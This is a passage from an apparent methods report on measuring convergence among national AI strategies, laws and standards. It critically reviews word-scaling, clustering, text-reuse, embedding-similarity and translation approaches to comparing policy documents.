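The Danish manifestos averaged about 1,200 words and the German ones about 10,300. To see whether length explained Wordfish's failure in Denmark, Hjorth and colleagues randomly deleted words from the German manifestos until they were about as short as the Danish ones. This removed roughly half of Wordfish's advantage in Germany. They attribute the rest to the more ideologically charged language of German parties. They advise researchers with short, ideologically similar texts and no known positions to gather more data.

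A rank correlation is a lenient test because a method can put parties in the right order while getting the distances between them badly wrong. Sigma-convergence depends on those distances. In *Validating Wordscores*, Bruinsma and Gemenis (2019) therefore used the concordance correlation, a stricter statistic that also falls when two measures differ in level or spread. They estimated the positions of 117 parties in 23 countries from manifestos for the 2009 European elections, using the 2004 manifestos as reference texts.

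On the left-right scale, Wordscores had a concordance of 0.2 to 0.55 with other measures, depending on the reference scores. The other measures, from an expert survey and two sets of human coders, had concordances of 0.75 to 0.87 with one another. Bruinsma and Gemenis also tried to predict which group each party joined in the European Parliament. Chance-corrected agreement with the actual groups was at most 0.20 for Wordscores, compared with 0.77 for the expert survey and 0.44 for the quick overall judgments of students who had read the manifestos. They concede that the experts may have had a party's group in mind when they placed it, but this is a less likely explanation for the students' result.

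Koljonen, Isotalo and colleagues (2022) found a similar ranking of methods in *Comparing computational and non-computational methods in party position estimation*, which analysed 49 Finnish manifestos from five elections. Wordscores estimates correlated with expert placements on the left-right scale at 0.47 to 0.63. Wordfish estimates did not correlate significantly with any of the four non-computational measures on that scale, although the corpus was larger than the minimum its inventors recommend. Koljonen and colleagues suspect that Wordfish picked up some unknown dimension, possibly the policy issues of the day. They consider Wordscores good enough for "a quick first look at party positions".

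Wordscores can often recover the order of parties when the researcher has good reference texts from the same country. The evidence that it recovers the distances between them is much weaker, and a convergence study would need both.

### Why AI strategies are hard to scale

Nobody appears to have published a Wordscores or Wordfish analysis of national AI strategies. One obstacle is that Wordscores requires reference texts whose positions the researcher is confident about. Researchers who study political parties can take those positions from expert surveys, but there seems to be no comparable survey of governments' AI policies.

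Laver and colleagues advise choosing reference texts with the same vocabulary and context as the documents to be scored. The EU's AI Act and the 2025 US AI Action Plan would therefore be a poor choice for the opposite ends of a strictness scale, because one is a law and the other is a plan. Legal vocabulary would count as strict, even in a statute that prohibited the regulation of AI.

For company safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues' rubric totals could serve as the known positions. However, company-specific vocabulary can distort the scores, because a word that appears in only one reference text receives that text's score. If only Anthropic's framework used the word "scaling", any later framework that used the word would move towards Anthropic's score, regardless of its commitments.

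National strategies also differ in several ways. A government can plan strict rules for risky systems and spend generously on research, so a single scale from permissive to strict describes only part of its policy. Riesch's Wordkrill extends Wordfish to several dimensions but forces them to be uncorrelated. This constraint would distort the results if, for example, governments that write more about regulation also tend to write more about ethics.

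The main dimension Wordfish finds could also reflect genre and length. Some strategies are short declarations, while others are long action plans with budgets, deadlines and lists of ministries. Wordfish adjusts for the total number of words but not for differences in the kind of material, so its scale could run from declaration to plan. Strategies also share many themes and much of their vocabulary, which makes them more like the texts for which Hjorth and colleagues recommend gathering more data. That is hard to do here because the number of countries is limited.

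Anyone who tries it anyway should check whether the estimated positions correlate with document length, publication year and document type. If positions closely follow publication year, for instance, the scale may be measuring when a government wrote its strategy rather than what it wants.

### Asking a language model for a position

A language model can read whole sentences instead of counting words. Le Mens and Gallego ask a model to place each sentence or short text on a named scale, then average its answers. For American senators, British manifestos and EU speeches, the best models' estimates correlated above 0.9 with benchmarks from experts, crowdworkers or roll-call votes. These results are better than those from Wordscores in the European and Finnish tests, although the texts and benchmarks differ.

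It is unclear whether this would carry over to AI strategies. A high correlation doesn't show that the distances between documents are the right size, since halving every distance would leave it unchanged. A model trained on thousands of articles about Chinese AI policy could also recognise China's strategy and score it on the country's reputation rather than the text. An easy test would be to swap the country names in two strategies and have the model score them again. Each text should keep its original score.

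The closest application to AI policy is Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, which covers strategies that 86 countries published between 2017 and 2026. Zhumadilov uses language models, checked against human judgment, to identify how governments frame AI and estimate how much each strategy emphasises each frame. In the preliminary results, strategies typically combine several frames, and capacity-building is the most common emphasis. Concern about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology is concentrated among lower-income countries and middle powers. Like topic shares, these scores describe the mix of frames in each strategy and don't place governments on a scale from permissive to strict.

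### Four groups of strategies

If countries differ in too many ways to place on a single scale, a researcher can group those with similar profiles. Antoine and Chalmers did this in *How countries write their AI futures* (May 2026) for 56 national strategies on x.Machina, a platform they co-founded for comparing AI governance documents. They wanted to know whether countries really follow an American model of innovation, a European model of regulation or a Chinese model of state-led development.

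They took each country's most recent strategy and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring doesn't depend on keywords, so two strategies can score alike even if they use different words. Clustering the eight scores produced four groups:

| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia |
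| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Mexico |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Argentina |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

None of these groups looks like a bloc led by the United States, the EU or China. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the three-model story is a poor guide to what strategies emphasise, which seems right on this evidence. They also make the bigger claim that it will mislead anyone trying to anticipate regulation. But Denmark can be in the growth-oriented group and still have some of the strictest AI rules in the world, because the AI Act applies across the EU and leaves Denmark with less need to discuss regulation in its national strategy.

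The horizontal axis of their map sets ethics and regulation against growth and innovation, while the vertical axis combines growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. Growth and innovation count on both axes, so a strategy with more about them moves on both at once. Even if the themes were independent and equally variable, axes built as simple sums and differences would have a correlation of −0.5. The overlap affects how the map looks more than it affects the groups, which are based on all eight scores.

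Some placements conflict with the topic-model study of 31 strategies. That study found a strong emphasis on control in Denmark, Germany and Sweden, but of the three, only Germany is in a group named after ethics and regulation on x.Machina. The topic-model study also grouped South Korea with Japan, while Antoine and Chalmers put South Korea with Germany. These differences may reflect changes in government priorities, since the later analysis uses newer documents, or they may come from the method. Scoring the older strategies with the later method would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

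### Which document represents a country

For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan. They note that the shorter and narrower legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on the map. They consider this "part of the point", because governments write each document for a particular purpose at a particular time.

That answer is reasonable if the map describes documents, but less satisfactory if it describes countries or is redone every year. Always using the latest document could make the United States appear to change its policy between 2025 and 2026, when the analyst had only switched from a comprehensive plan to a set of proposals for Congress. Several such switches in the same direction could look like convergence.

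Researchers could instead decide in advance what kind of document qualifies, such as a plan that covers the whole government, and apply that rule at every date. They could also score every plausible document for each country. If the two American texts were further apart than the Action Plan is from Germany's strategy, a single point for the United States would be misleading, and the map should show a range.

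### The Brookings clusters

An earlier attempt shows how much depends on how the groups are constructed. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, published by the Brookings Institution, compared 34 countries on six elements: data management, algorithmic management, AI governance, capacity development, industries and public services. For each element, they recorded which components a strategy discussed and then sorted the countries into high, medium and low clusters, so each country has six ratings instead of a place in one overall group.

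The United States rated high on all six elements and Canada rated low on all six. Russia rated high on algorithmic management, which covers ethics, bias, transparency and trust, while China rated low. The Russian result surprised Denford and colleagues, who suggest that some countries with high governance ratings may not intend to follow through fully. The ratings describe only what a document discusses.

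The labels can also mislead. In data management, countries in the medium cluster plan to exchange data with other nations but leave out data security, and countries in the high cluster do the opposite. These are different policies, and it isn't obvious that one amounts to more data management than the other.

Only three pairs of countries had identical profiles: Belgium and the UK, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. These matches may be due to chance rather than similar views on AI. The 34 countries form 561 pairs. If any two countries had a 40 per cent chance of getting the same rating on each element, independently of the other elements, the expected number of identical pairs would be $561 \times 0.4^6$, or about 2.3.

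Denford and colleagues also looked for links between the clusters and the Global AI Index, which ranks countries on matters such as talent, infrastructure and research. This check is sensible because it uses information from outside the strategies. But they describe only eight correlations, while six elements, three clusters and seven parts of the index allow 126. If they tested all of them at the usual 5 per cent level, about six would look significant by chance.

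The Brookings and x.Machina analyses have one result in common, which is that China, India and Japan belong together. Denford and colleagues describe all three as mainly interested in the promise of AI, and Antoine and Chalmers put them in the same group. But the Brookings ratings separate India from China on algorithmic management, where India has all four components and China has none.

### Why clustering always finds groups

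Most common clustering methods return groups whether or not the data contain any. In k-means, one of the simplest, the researcher chooses the number of groups, and the software normally returns that many. It places one centre per group among the data, assigns every country to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the countries assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

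Suppose twelve countries have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12. The scores are evenly spaced, so there are no natural groups, but k-means with three centres can still divide them into 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. This separates the countries at 4 and 5, which are one point apart, but puts those at 1 and 4, which are three points apart, in the same group. Plausible names for the groups would make the boundaries look more meaningful than they are.

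Antoine and Chalmers's article doesn't name their clustering method or report a test of whether the groups are stable. Several tests would help.

One way to test whether the groups are stable is to remove ten countries at random, cluster the rest again, and repeat this many times. If Germany and Saudi Arabia belong together, they should share a group in nearly every run that includes both. The researcher can compare two groupings by counting the pairs of countries that both groupings put together or both keep apart. Two random groupings of 56 countries into four equal groups would agree on about 64 per cent of pairs, so this count needs a correction for chance, just as agreement between coders does. The adjusted Rand index makes that correction, so that 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

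Another test is to cluster artificial data that have no groups. The researcher generates 56 artificial countries from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real scores, then clusters them in the same way. If the real groups are no tighter or better separated than the artificial ones, it is safest to describe countries as varying continuously and the group boundaries as drawn for convenience.

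The researcher should also vary each choice that had a reasonable alternative, including the number of groups, the scoring method and the document used for each country. Antoine and Chalmers have shown that one country moves when its document changes. Testing the other 55 in the same way would show how many of them also move. The low-salience group deserves particular attention because its members engage only lightly with all eight themes. They may have similar policies, or they may just have written short or unusual documents.

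Even stable groups are a poor measure of convergence. A researcher who sorts the strategies of 2019 and 2025 into four groups each time will find four groups in both years, however similar the countries have become. The average distance between countries' theme scores is a better measure because it would fall if their emphases had converged, provided that the countries, the kind of document and the scoring were the same at both dates.

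## Measuring shared wording and closeness of meaning in laws and standards

If researchers score strategies on themes, the distance between two countries depends on the themes the researchers chose. They can avoid choosing themes by comparing the documents directly, either looking for copied passages or measuring how close the vocabulary or meaning is. Most research on copying comes from the United States, where legislatures publish thousands of bills in one language and in similar formats.

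### How software finds copied passages

Text-reuse software looks for stretches of similar wording in two documents, even if the rest of the documents have nothing in common. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which comes from research on genetic sequences. The software lines up two texts character by character and adds up points. In their version, a matching character adds 2 points and a mismatch subtracts 1. If one text contains extra words, the software can leave a gap in the other, which subtracts 5 points plus half a point per character. It then reports the stretch with the highest score.

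The invented provision "providers must report serious incidents" has 39 characters including spaces, and an identical copy scores 78. Replacing "must" with "may" in the other text lowers the score to 64.5, while keeping "must" and adding "without undue delay" lowers it to 63. Turning the duty into an option therefore lowers the score less than adding a deadline does.

Wilkerson and colleagues applied the method to every bill in the 2009–10 US Congress to find shared policy ideas, meaning similar grants of legal authority, such as a duty on employers to give nursing mothers breaks. The bills contained 119,704 distinct sections, or 7.2 billion possible pairs. To save time, they compared only the 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five ten-word phrases.

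To find out which scores indicate a shared idea, three annotators labelled 3,400 matches between other bills and the health-care law known as Obamacare. They agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. Because only 16 per cent of the matches contained a shared idea, this corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.63 or more. The largest group of matches was boilerplate, such as standard provisions that set up commissions or require reports. The team trained a classifier to remove boilerplate and set a score threshold of 1,046 points for the remaining matches.

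With this threshold, the method found 97 per cent of the shared ideas (its recall), but only 65 per cent of the matches it flagged were shared ideas (its precision). It classified 92 per cent of matches correctly, but rejecting every match would have been correct 84 per cent of the time. Most of the false alarms were boilerplate that the classifier had missed, so the team labelled another 2,000 matches to improve it.

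The method works well for tracing where a law's text came from. Of Obamacare's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of earlier bills. About a quarter of the matching bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law. Two governments could likewise share many provisions and still disagree about how strictly to regulate AI.

### A test on half a million state bills

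*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used the same algorithm on about 500,000 state bills, but matched words rather than characters. For each bill, a search engine picked the 500 most similar bills, and the algorithm compared the bill with those. The study did not require shared ten-word phrases because states format their bills differently.

Their correction for boilerplate needs no hand labelling. It lowers a match's score if many other matches use the same words:

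$$S^* = S\,(1 - \bar{c})$$

Here $S$ is the match's original score and $\bar{c}$ is its average similarity in vocabulary, from 0 to 1, to 1,000 other matches drawn at random. A match made of stock phrases, with a score of 200 and a $\bar{c}$ of 0.6, would have an adjusted score of 80. A match in more unusual language, with a score of 120 and a $\bar{c}$ of 0.1, would have an adjusted score of 108 and rank higher.

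Linder and colleagues tested the adjusted scores in three ways. The most direct test used tables from the National Conference of State Legislatures, each listing bills on the same subject. For 1,000 of these bills, the team checked whether high-scoring pairs came from the same table. They combined precision and recall into a single figure, which would be 1 for perfect sorting and was 0.06 for random guessing. The figure was 0.17 for alignment and 0.15 for a simple comparison of vocabulary. High-scoring pairs were usually in the same table, but most pairs from the same table had low scores.

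In the other two tests, states that had often imitated each other's policies shared more text, and high scores were more common when the sponsors of two bills held similar political views. All these results support using high scores as evidence that policies are related, but they do not show that the bills impose the same duties. Because the tables group bills by subject, it is unsurprising that ignoring word order made so little difference.

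The team then compared the two parties. Pairs of bills from different states scored 14.2 on average when both bills were Republican and 13.2 when both were Democratic, a small difference. But 0.66 per cent of the Republican pairs scored above 100, compared with 0.43 per cent of the Democratic pairs. A study of convergence that tracked only the average similarity of all pairs could likewise miss a rise in copying, because nearly all pairs of bills have almost nothing in common.

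### When boilerplate is the policy

Removing boilerplate can also remove provisions that matter to a study of AI policy. Roughly 30 per cent of the 1,804 AI bills collected for *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) focus on setting up task forces. Wilkerson and colleagues' classifier treats commissions and reports as boilerplate, so it would probably discard the main provisions of many of these bills.

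These methods can also miss shared definitions. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system using a run of 30 words that also appears in the 2023 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The run has about 200 characters, so it would score just over 400 points in Wilkerson and colleagues' system, far below their threshold of 1,046. Linder and colleagues' correction would lower the definition's score further each time another legislature copied it, because its words would appear in more of the other matches. Yet a clause that every legislature adopts is a clear case of convergence in wording. To trace a single definition, a researcher would do better to search for its distinctive phrases and record when each law adopted them.

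### Copying in American AI policy

Pham and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, compared the bills in their study with two model bills, drafts that outside organisations write for legislators to adopt. One came from the software company Workday and the other from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Only a handful of bills each year, including the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 in Congress, resembled the Lawyers' Committee's draft. Bills resembling Workday's draft were markedly rarer in 2025 than in 2024.

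The collection ends in mid-April 2025, so part of that drop may be due to the shorter period, although many state legislatures introduce most of their bills early in the year. The team also cut 245 long bills down to the passages around AI keywords, which left 23 per cent of their words on average. The comparison therefore excluded any copied passages elsewhere in those bills.

Eunji Emily Kim (2025), in the dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Some were similar because legislators had reintroduced a bill in a later session or filed duplicates in the same one. Bills from different states sometimes used similar rhetoric, but they reused little text from other states' earlier sessions. A conference paper on what seems to be the same set of bills, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*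 (2026), finds that copying between states is rare and mostly concerns definitions. A researcher who averaged similarity across all the bills would therefore count one state's repeated attempts to pass a bill as agreement. Comparing only bills from different states, as Linder and colleagues did, avoids this.

Copying is more common on some subjects. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, a Massachusetts bill reproduces California's law on the most capable AI models, while most other states' bills on the subject add provisions of their own.

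Two states can also have similar texts because both copied a third party. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected the advice on AI that 35 states and Puerto Rico give their schools. Wyoming had used a template from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, word for word, while West Virginia and Utah had adapted it. Software that compared only the states' documents would show that Wyoming's and Utah's were alike, and a reader could easily conclude that one state had copied the other. The states cited one another's work 61 times, but they adopted something specific in only eight of these cases.

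Memon and colleagues also found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases when they compared the guidance with TeachAI's. This count exaggerates the amount of shared text because the phrases overlap. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, so 69 such passages in the states' 1,539 pages would be enough to produce the total.

### Cosine similarity

Text-reuse software misses most paraphrases. A common alternative is to compare the vocabulary of two whole documents using cosine similarity. The researcher turns each document into a list of word counts, $x$ and $y$, and calculates

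$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies each word's count in one document by its count in the other and adds up the results. The denominator adjusts for length, so a document has a similarity of 1 with two copies of itself joined together. Two documents with no words in common have a similarity of 0.

Word counts can make a duty look like a permission, as the invented drafts on high-risk systems showed. "Providers must report serious incidents" and "providers may report serious incidents" share four of their five words, so their similarity is $4 / (\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5})$, or 0.8. "Developers shall disclose major accidents" imposes nearly the same duty as the first sentence, but their similarity is 0 because they share no words.

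Shared formal wording raises the score further. If the documents containing the "must" and "may" sentences also had 20 other words in common, each used once, their similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Governments that adopted the same drafting manual could therefore seem to be converging on policy.

Researchers often give less weight to words that are common throughout the corpus. This reduces the effect of formalities but, like deleting common words, it also reduces the effect of "must" and "may".

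### Sentence embeddings

Researchers can use embeddings, which BERTopic uses to group texts, to recognise paraphrases. A language model called a sentence encoder produces an embedding for each sentence, and the researcher compares the embeddings using the same cosine formula. Developers usually train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as paraphrases, or questions with their answers. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. A trained encoder should place "developers shall disclose major accidents" close to "providers must report serious incidents", although the two have no words in common.

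The unrelated texts in training are mostly about other subjects, so the encoder mainly learns to tell subjects apart. It learns much less about smaller differences, such as whether a sentence about reporting incidents uses "must" or "may". Two documents can therefore get a high similarity score just because both are about AI.

Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, found that passages with high similarity scores often share no policy idea. They drew 5,400 pairs of subsections from congressional bills, all with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85, and nine annotators judged whether each pair shared a policy idea. The annotators agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.81. After the team removed boilerplate, 4,721 pairs remained, and 51 per cent of them shared no policy idea. The encoder was an early one, and a newer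 model would give a different figure.

Kim and colleagues then trained language models on the annotators' judgments to teach them which differences matter in legislation. The models sorted pairs into five classes, from identical to unrelated. The best model scored 80 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a classifier based on Smith-Waterman scores got 38. That model did worst on subsections that share less than half of their text, scoring 52. This weakness may matter for comparing AI laws, because many pairs are likely to be alike in only some provisions.

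The language model's advantage was much smaller on pairs of whole bill sections that Wilkerson and colleagues had labelled for their own study. The model classified 52 per cent of these pairs correctly and alignment 43 per cent, and the two methods' scores correlated about equally with the labels. Training on human judgments helps, but a model that does well on subsections of congressional bills may do considerably worse on the EU's AI Act or a company's safety framework.

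### What counts as a high score

A similarity of 0.9 between two AI laws means little until the researcher knows what other pairs of documents score with the same method. Four comparisons would help:

| An AI law compared with | What the score would show |
|---|---|
| A law on another subject from the same legislature | How much similarity comes from legal style |
| A news article about AI | How much comes from the subject |
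| The same law with every "must" and "shall" changed to "may" | Whether the method responds to the loss of duties |
| AI laws that experts have judged equivalent, partly alike or opposed | Which scores go with real likeness |

Suppose the two AI laws score 0.90, an AI law and a fisheries law score 0.75, and the version without duties scores 0.99 against the original. Legal style alone would then produce a score of 0.75. The score would also barely depend on whether a law imposes duties, so the 0.90 would be almost no evidence that the two AI laws are equally strict.

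The expert judgments should include pairs of laws on the same subject that take opposite positions, such as a ban on police use of facial recognition and a law that authorises it. Without such pairs, a method could pass the test just by matching subjects, as it could in Linder and colleagues' test with the tables of bills.

A study of convergence needs these comparisons at both dates. If the average similarity of AI laws rose from 0.85 to 0.90 while the average for unrelated laws from the same countries rose from 0.70 to 0.75, a general change in how legislatures write could explain the whole increase among AI laws.

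### The AI Act and three ethical theories

In *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026) used embeddings to find which of three ethical theories is closest to the Act. They used encyclopedia entries on deontology (which judges actions by duties and rules), consequentialism (which judges them by their results) and virtue ethics (which focuses on character). They compared each entry with the Act's preamble, which gives its reasons and aims, and with its legal provisions.

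Albayrakoglu and Aydin used eight encoders, whose raw scores differed widely. The entry on virtue ethics and the preamble scored 0.93 with one encoder and 0.35 with another. The first encoder gave every combination of entry and section a score between 0.92 and 0.94, so its higher score doesn't indicate a closer relationship. Albayrakoglu and Aydin therefore compared only the rankings.

They also tried three ways of getting from sentences to documents. One averages all the sentence embeddings in each document and compares the two averages. Another compares every sentence in one document with every sentence in the other and averages the results. The last does the same with blocks of three, five or ten sentences. This choice can matter more than the texts. With one encoder, the entries on virtue ethics and deontology have a similarity of 0.79 if the researcher compares the averages and 0.27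 if the researcher compares sentence by sentence. A simple formula connects the two results for encoders that give every embedding the same length:

$$S_P = R_A\,R_B\,S_C$$

$S_P$ is the sentence-by-sentence similarity, and $S_C$ is the similarity of the averages. $R_A$ and $R_B$ measure, from 0 to 1, how tightly each document's sentences cluster around a common meaning. For these two entries, $R_A$ is 0.60 and $R_B$ is 0.56, and $0.60 \times 0.56 \times 0.79$ is about 0.27.

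The formula shows how sentence-by-sentence similarity can mislead researchers studying convergence. If two governments cut the digressions from their AI strategies, so that $R$ rose from 0.5 to 0.6 for both, this similarity would increase by 44 per cent even if the strategies' average meanings were no closer than before.

Deontology ranked first with all eight encoders and every method of combining sentences, for both the preamble and the provisions. The order of the other two theories varied. Consequentialism always came second when Albayrakoglu and Aydin compared averages, but with the other methods virtue ethics ranked above it in six to eight of the 16 combinations of encoder and section.

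Deontology's first place is therefore very reliable, but it may not be valid evidence about the Act's ethics. Albayrakoglu and Aydin concede that deontology may have ranked first because of legal style. An encyclopedia entry on deontology is full of duties, rights and prohibitions, and so is almost any statute. Agreement between the eight encoders doesn't rule this out, because most of them are derived from BERT and they could all score legal style as moral content.

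In the published scores, deontology's lead over the second-placed theory is larger in the provisions than in the preamble with every encoder (0.109 compared with 0.079 for one of them). Legal style could produce this difference, because the provisions are written as rules and the preamble as explanation. But the provisions also contain the actual duties, so a real affinity with deontology could produce it too.

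Albayrakoglu and Aydin note that legal scholars also describe the Act's aims as rights-based, and they see this agreement as strengthening both kinds of evidence. The agreement adds little if the encoders would give the same answer for any law. They recommend comparing the Act with a large collection of other legislation, though even a few laws on fisheries or customs duties would be a good start. If deontology also ranked first for those laws, its top rank for the AI Act would not be evidence that the Act is distinctive.

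### Crosswalks between AI standards

Standards specialists compare documents by hand, using tables called crosswalks. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes crosswalks between its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To make a crosswalk, someone who knows both documents goes through one of them item by item and lists the items in the other that address the same subject. A company that follows one document can then see how much of the other it already meets.

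Two items can belong together in a crosswalk without being equivalent. Under NIST's framework, organisations should communicate incidents to the people concerned, including affected communities. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on communicating incidents to the users of an AI system. Pairing these is reasonable, but an organisation could satisfy the ISO control by telling only the system's users. NIST's guidance on mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents includes a way to record such differences, which is to state whether two items are equal, one contains the other, or they only overlap. Without this information, a count of paired items has the same weakness as METR's list of elements in safety frameworks, where companies with very different commitments look identical.

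A crosswalk could also be used to test software that matches standards automatically, though there seems to be no well-known test of this kind for AI standards. The software would need to be very precise. NIST's framework has 72 subcategories and the main annex of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, so there are 2,736 possible pairs. Suppose a crosswalk lists 100 of these, and the software finds 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 2,636 pairs, or about 132. Only 41 per cent of the software's matches would then be in the crosswalk.

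Some of the extra matches might be correct, because whoever wrote the crosswalk may have overlooked a connection or decided it was too weak to list. Kim and colleagues similarly object that an earlier study, which matched EU directives with the British regulations that implement them, ignored other legal texts that may also be related. A researcher could check the extra matches by mixing a sample of them with pairs from the crosswalk and asking specialists to judge them all without knowing which are which. Adding some random pairs would show how often the specialists see a connection between any two items about managing AI risk.

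## Comparing documents written in different languages

Software that compares wording cannot compare a Chinese regulation with an American one directly, because the texts share almost no words. Many researchers avoid the problem by studying only documents in English. Others translate everything, analyse each language separately, or use embeddings that cover several languages. Each choice can make governments look more or less alike than they are.

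### What an English-only rule leaves out

Faveri and Bhasin coded only strategies in English, and they acknowledge that those in other languages may contain goals and principles they missed. Their appendix marks 20 strategies as not in English. If none of these supported research, the share supporting it would be 71 out of 94 instead of 71 out of 74, and the match rate would fall from 92 to 63 per cent. This is unlikely, because nearly every government wants research. The number that include human rights as a goal is harder to guess, and the true share could be anywhere from 24 to 46 per cent.

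A less visible problem is that when countries publish in both English and their own language, the English editions may be more alike than the originals. A government that translates its strategy is probably writing for investors, researchers and officials abroad, so it has reason to shorten the parts on domestic administration and use the vocabulary of international organisations. Suppose two strategies share six themes and each has four more of its own. They have six of 14 themes in common, or 43 per cent. If each English edition drops three of the four unshared themes, the editions have six of eight in common, or 75 per cent. Someone who reads both languages could check for this by comparing the two editions for a few countries.

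*Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications* (2025), a framework for validating multilingual text analysis, describes two biases. Resource bias occurs when the availability of documents differs systematically between languages, and retrieval bias occurs when a search works better in one language than in another. For example, a search for a literal translation of "AI strategy" could miss documents that governments call action plans or policy frameworks. Either bias can create a false trend if more governments start to publish in English.

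### Early tests of machine translation

*Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Comparative Politics* (Lucas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2015) describes three ways to handle several languages. Coders can read each document in its original language and apply a shared codebook, as the Manifesto Project's coders do. Researchers can translate everything into one language. They can also use a model that represents several languages at once, which in 2015 meant a specialised topic model and now usually means multilingual embeddings.

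Lucas and colleagues tried translation on thousands of Arabic and Chinese social media posts from June 2013 about Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents on US surveillance. They translated both sets into English with Google Translate, so that both went through the same process, and fitted a topic model. Google Translate often misspelled the surname as "Snowdon" when translating the Chinese posts. An ordinary topic model gave this misspelling its own topic, made up almost entirely of Chinese posts, as if only Chinese users had discussed the subject.

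The team solved this with a structural topic model that let the vocabulary within a topic vary by language. The model then placed the misspelling in the same topic as "Snowden". This approach has a drawback in a study of AI policy. If Chinese documents use "stability" more often when they discuss safety, the model cannot show whether the difference comes from the translation or from the policy.

De Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher carried out a much larger test in *No Longer Lost in Translation* (2018), using European Parliament debates that professional translators had translated into English. They put the Danish, French, German, Polish and Spanish versions through Google Translate and compared the results with the official English. Across 11,469 pairs of documents, the word counts had an average cosine similarity of 0.92. The two versions' topic shares had an average correlation of 0.80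 within each document, and about 0.70 when the team compared each topic's shares across documents.

These results are good enough for a rough comparison of subjects. But the team removed common words first, so the test provides little evidence about whether translation preserves the difference between "must" and "may". The test also did not include Chinese. Two English versions of the same debate score 0.92 rather than 1, so translation alone can make identical policies look slightly different.

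### Newer tests

The 2018 test used translations from just before Google switched to neural networks, so current systems should do better. Licht, Sczepanski and colleagues (2024), in *No More Cost in Translation*, repeated the test with a free model and got almost the same average similarity for word counts. They also trained text classifiers on translated documents, and using free models lowered a score that combines precision and recall by only 0.007. Translating 18 million characters cost about €2 with a free model, compared with €327 at Google's prices.

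Free models also suit studies of change over time, because a researcher can keep using the same version. Someone who used a commercial service to translate the 2019 strategies in 2019 and the 2025 strategies in 2025 would probably have used two different systems, so part of any difference between the two sets of translations could come from the systems.

De Vries and colleagues left open whether translation errors are random. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) suggests that they are not. In speeches from the European Parliament in 21 languages, translation quality varied with the subject and, for most pairs of languages, with the speaker's party. Unlike random errors, errors that depend on political content do not cancel out, so they could shift the estimated position of a whole group of governments.

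Poor translation is no longer a strong reason to leave a strategy out of a hand count. De Vries and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people can reliably categorise machine-translated newspaper articles. A coder could do the same with strategies and ask a native speaker to check the passages that a conclusion depends on.

### Multilingual embeddings

Multilingual encoders are meant to make translation unnecessary by placing sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language, but their embeddings also reflect the language itself. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) tested several search methods and found that most favoured documents in the language of the query. France's strategy could therefore seem closer to Quebec's than to Germany's partly because France's and Quebec's are both in French.

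Researchers can remove some of this effect. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to remove information about a text's language or source, and measures of similarity and clustering improved in every task they tried. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) asked whether this is possible without labelling each document's language. Two of their six collections contained Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian. They clustered the embeddings and then removed the differences between clusters, which worked as well as using the true language labels. Afterwards, a text's counterpart in another language was among its ten nearest neighbours at least 97 per cent of the time.

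The result is encouraging for search, but it also suggests caution in clustering AI strategies. On the Swiss texts, the software found groups on its own that essentially matched the languages. Strategies clustered in their original languages could also be grouped by language, even if the clusters looked like political blocs.

Removing the effect of language is also riskier for strategies than for Swiss law. The Swiss collections contain the same texts in all three languages, so any average difference between the languages has nothing to do with content. But if China is the only country in a study that writes in Chinese, the average difference between Chinese and the other languages includes any difference in policy. These methods make the average embedding the same for every language, so they would erase that difference, and a researcher could mistake the result for complete convergence.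 It would be safer to learn the adjustment from documents with official versions in several languages, such as the AI Act or United Nations resolutions, and then apply it to the strategies.

### Validation at every stage

*Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications* argues that researchers should check at four stages whether languages are comparable, because a good result at the end cannot correct a biased selection at the start. It draws on a review of 854 text-analysis studies from 2016 to 2020, few of which reported such checks. This report adds the examples from AI policy.

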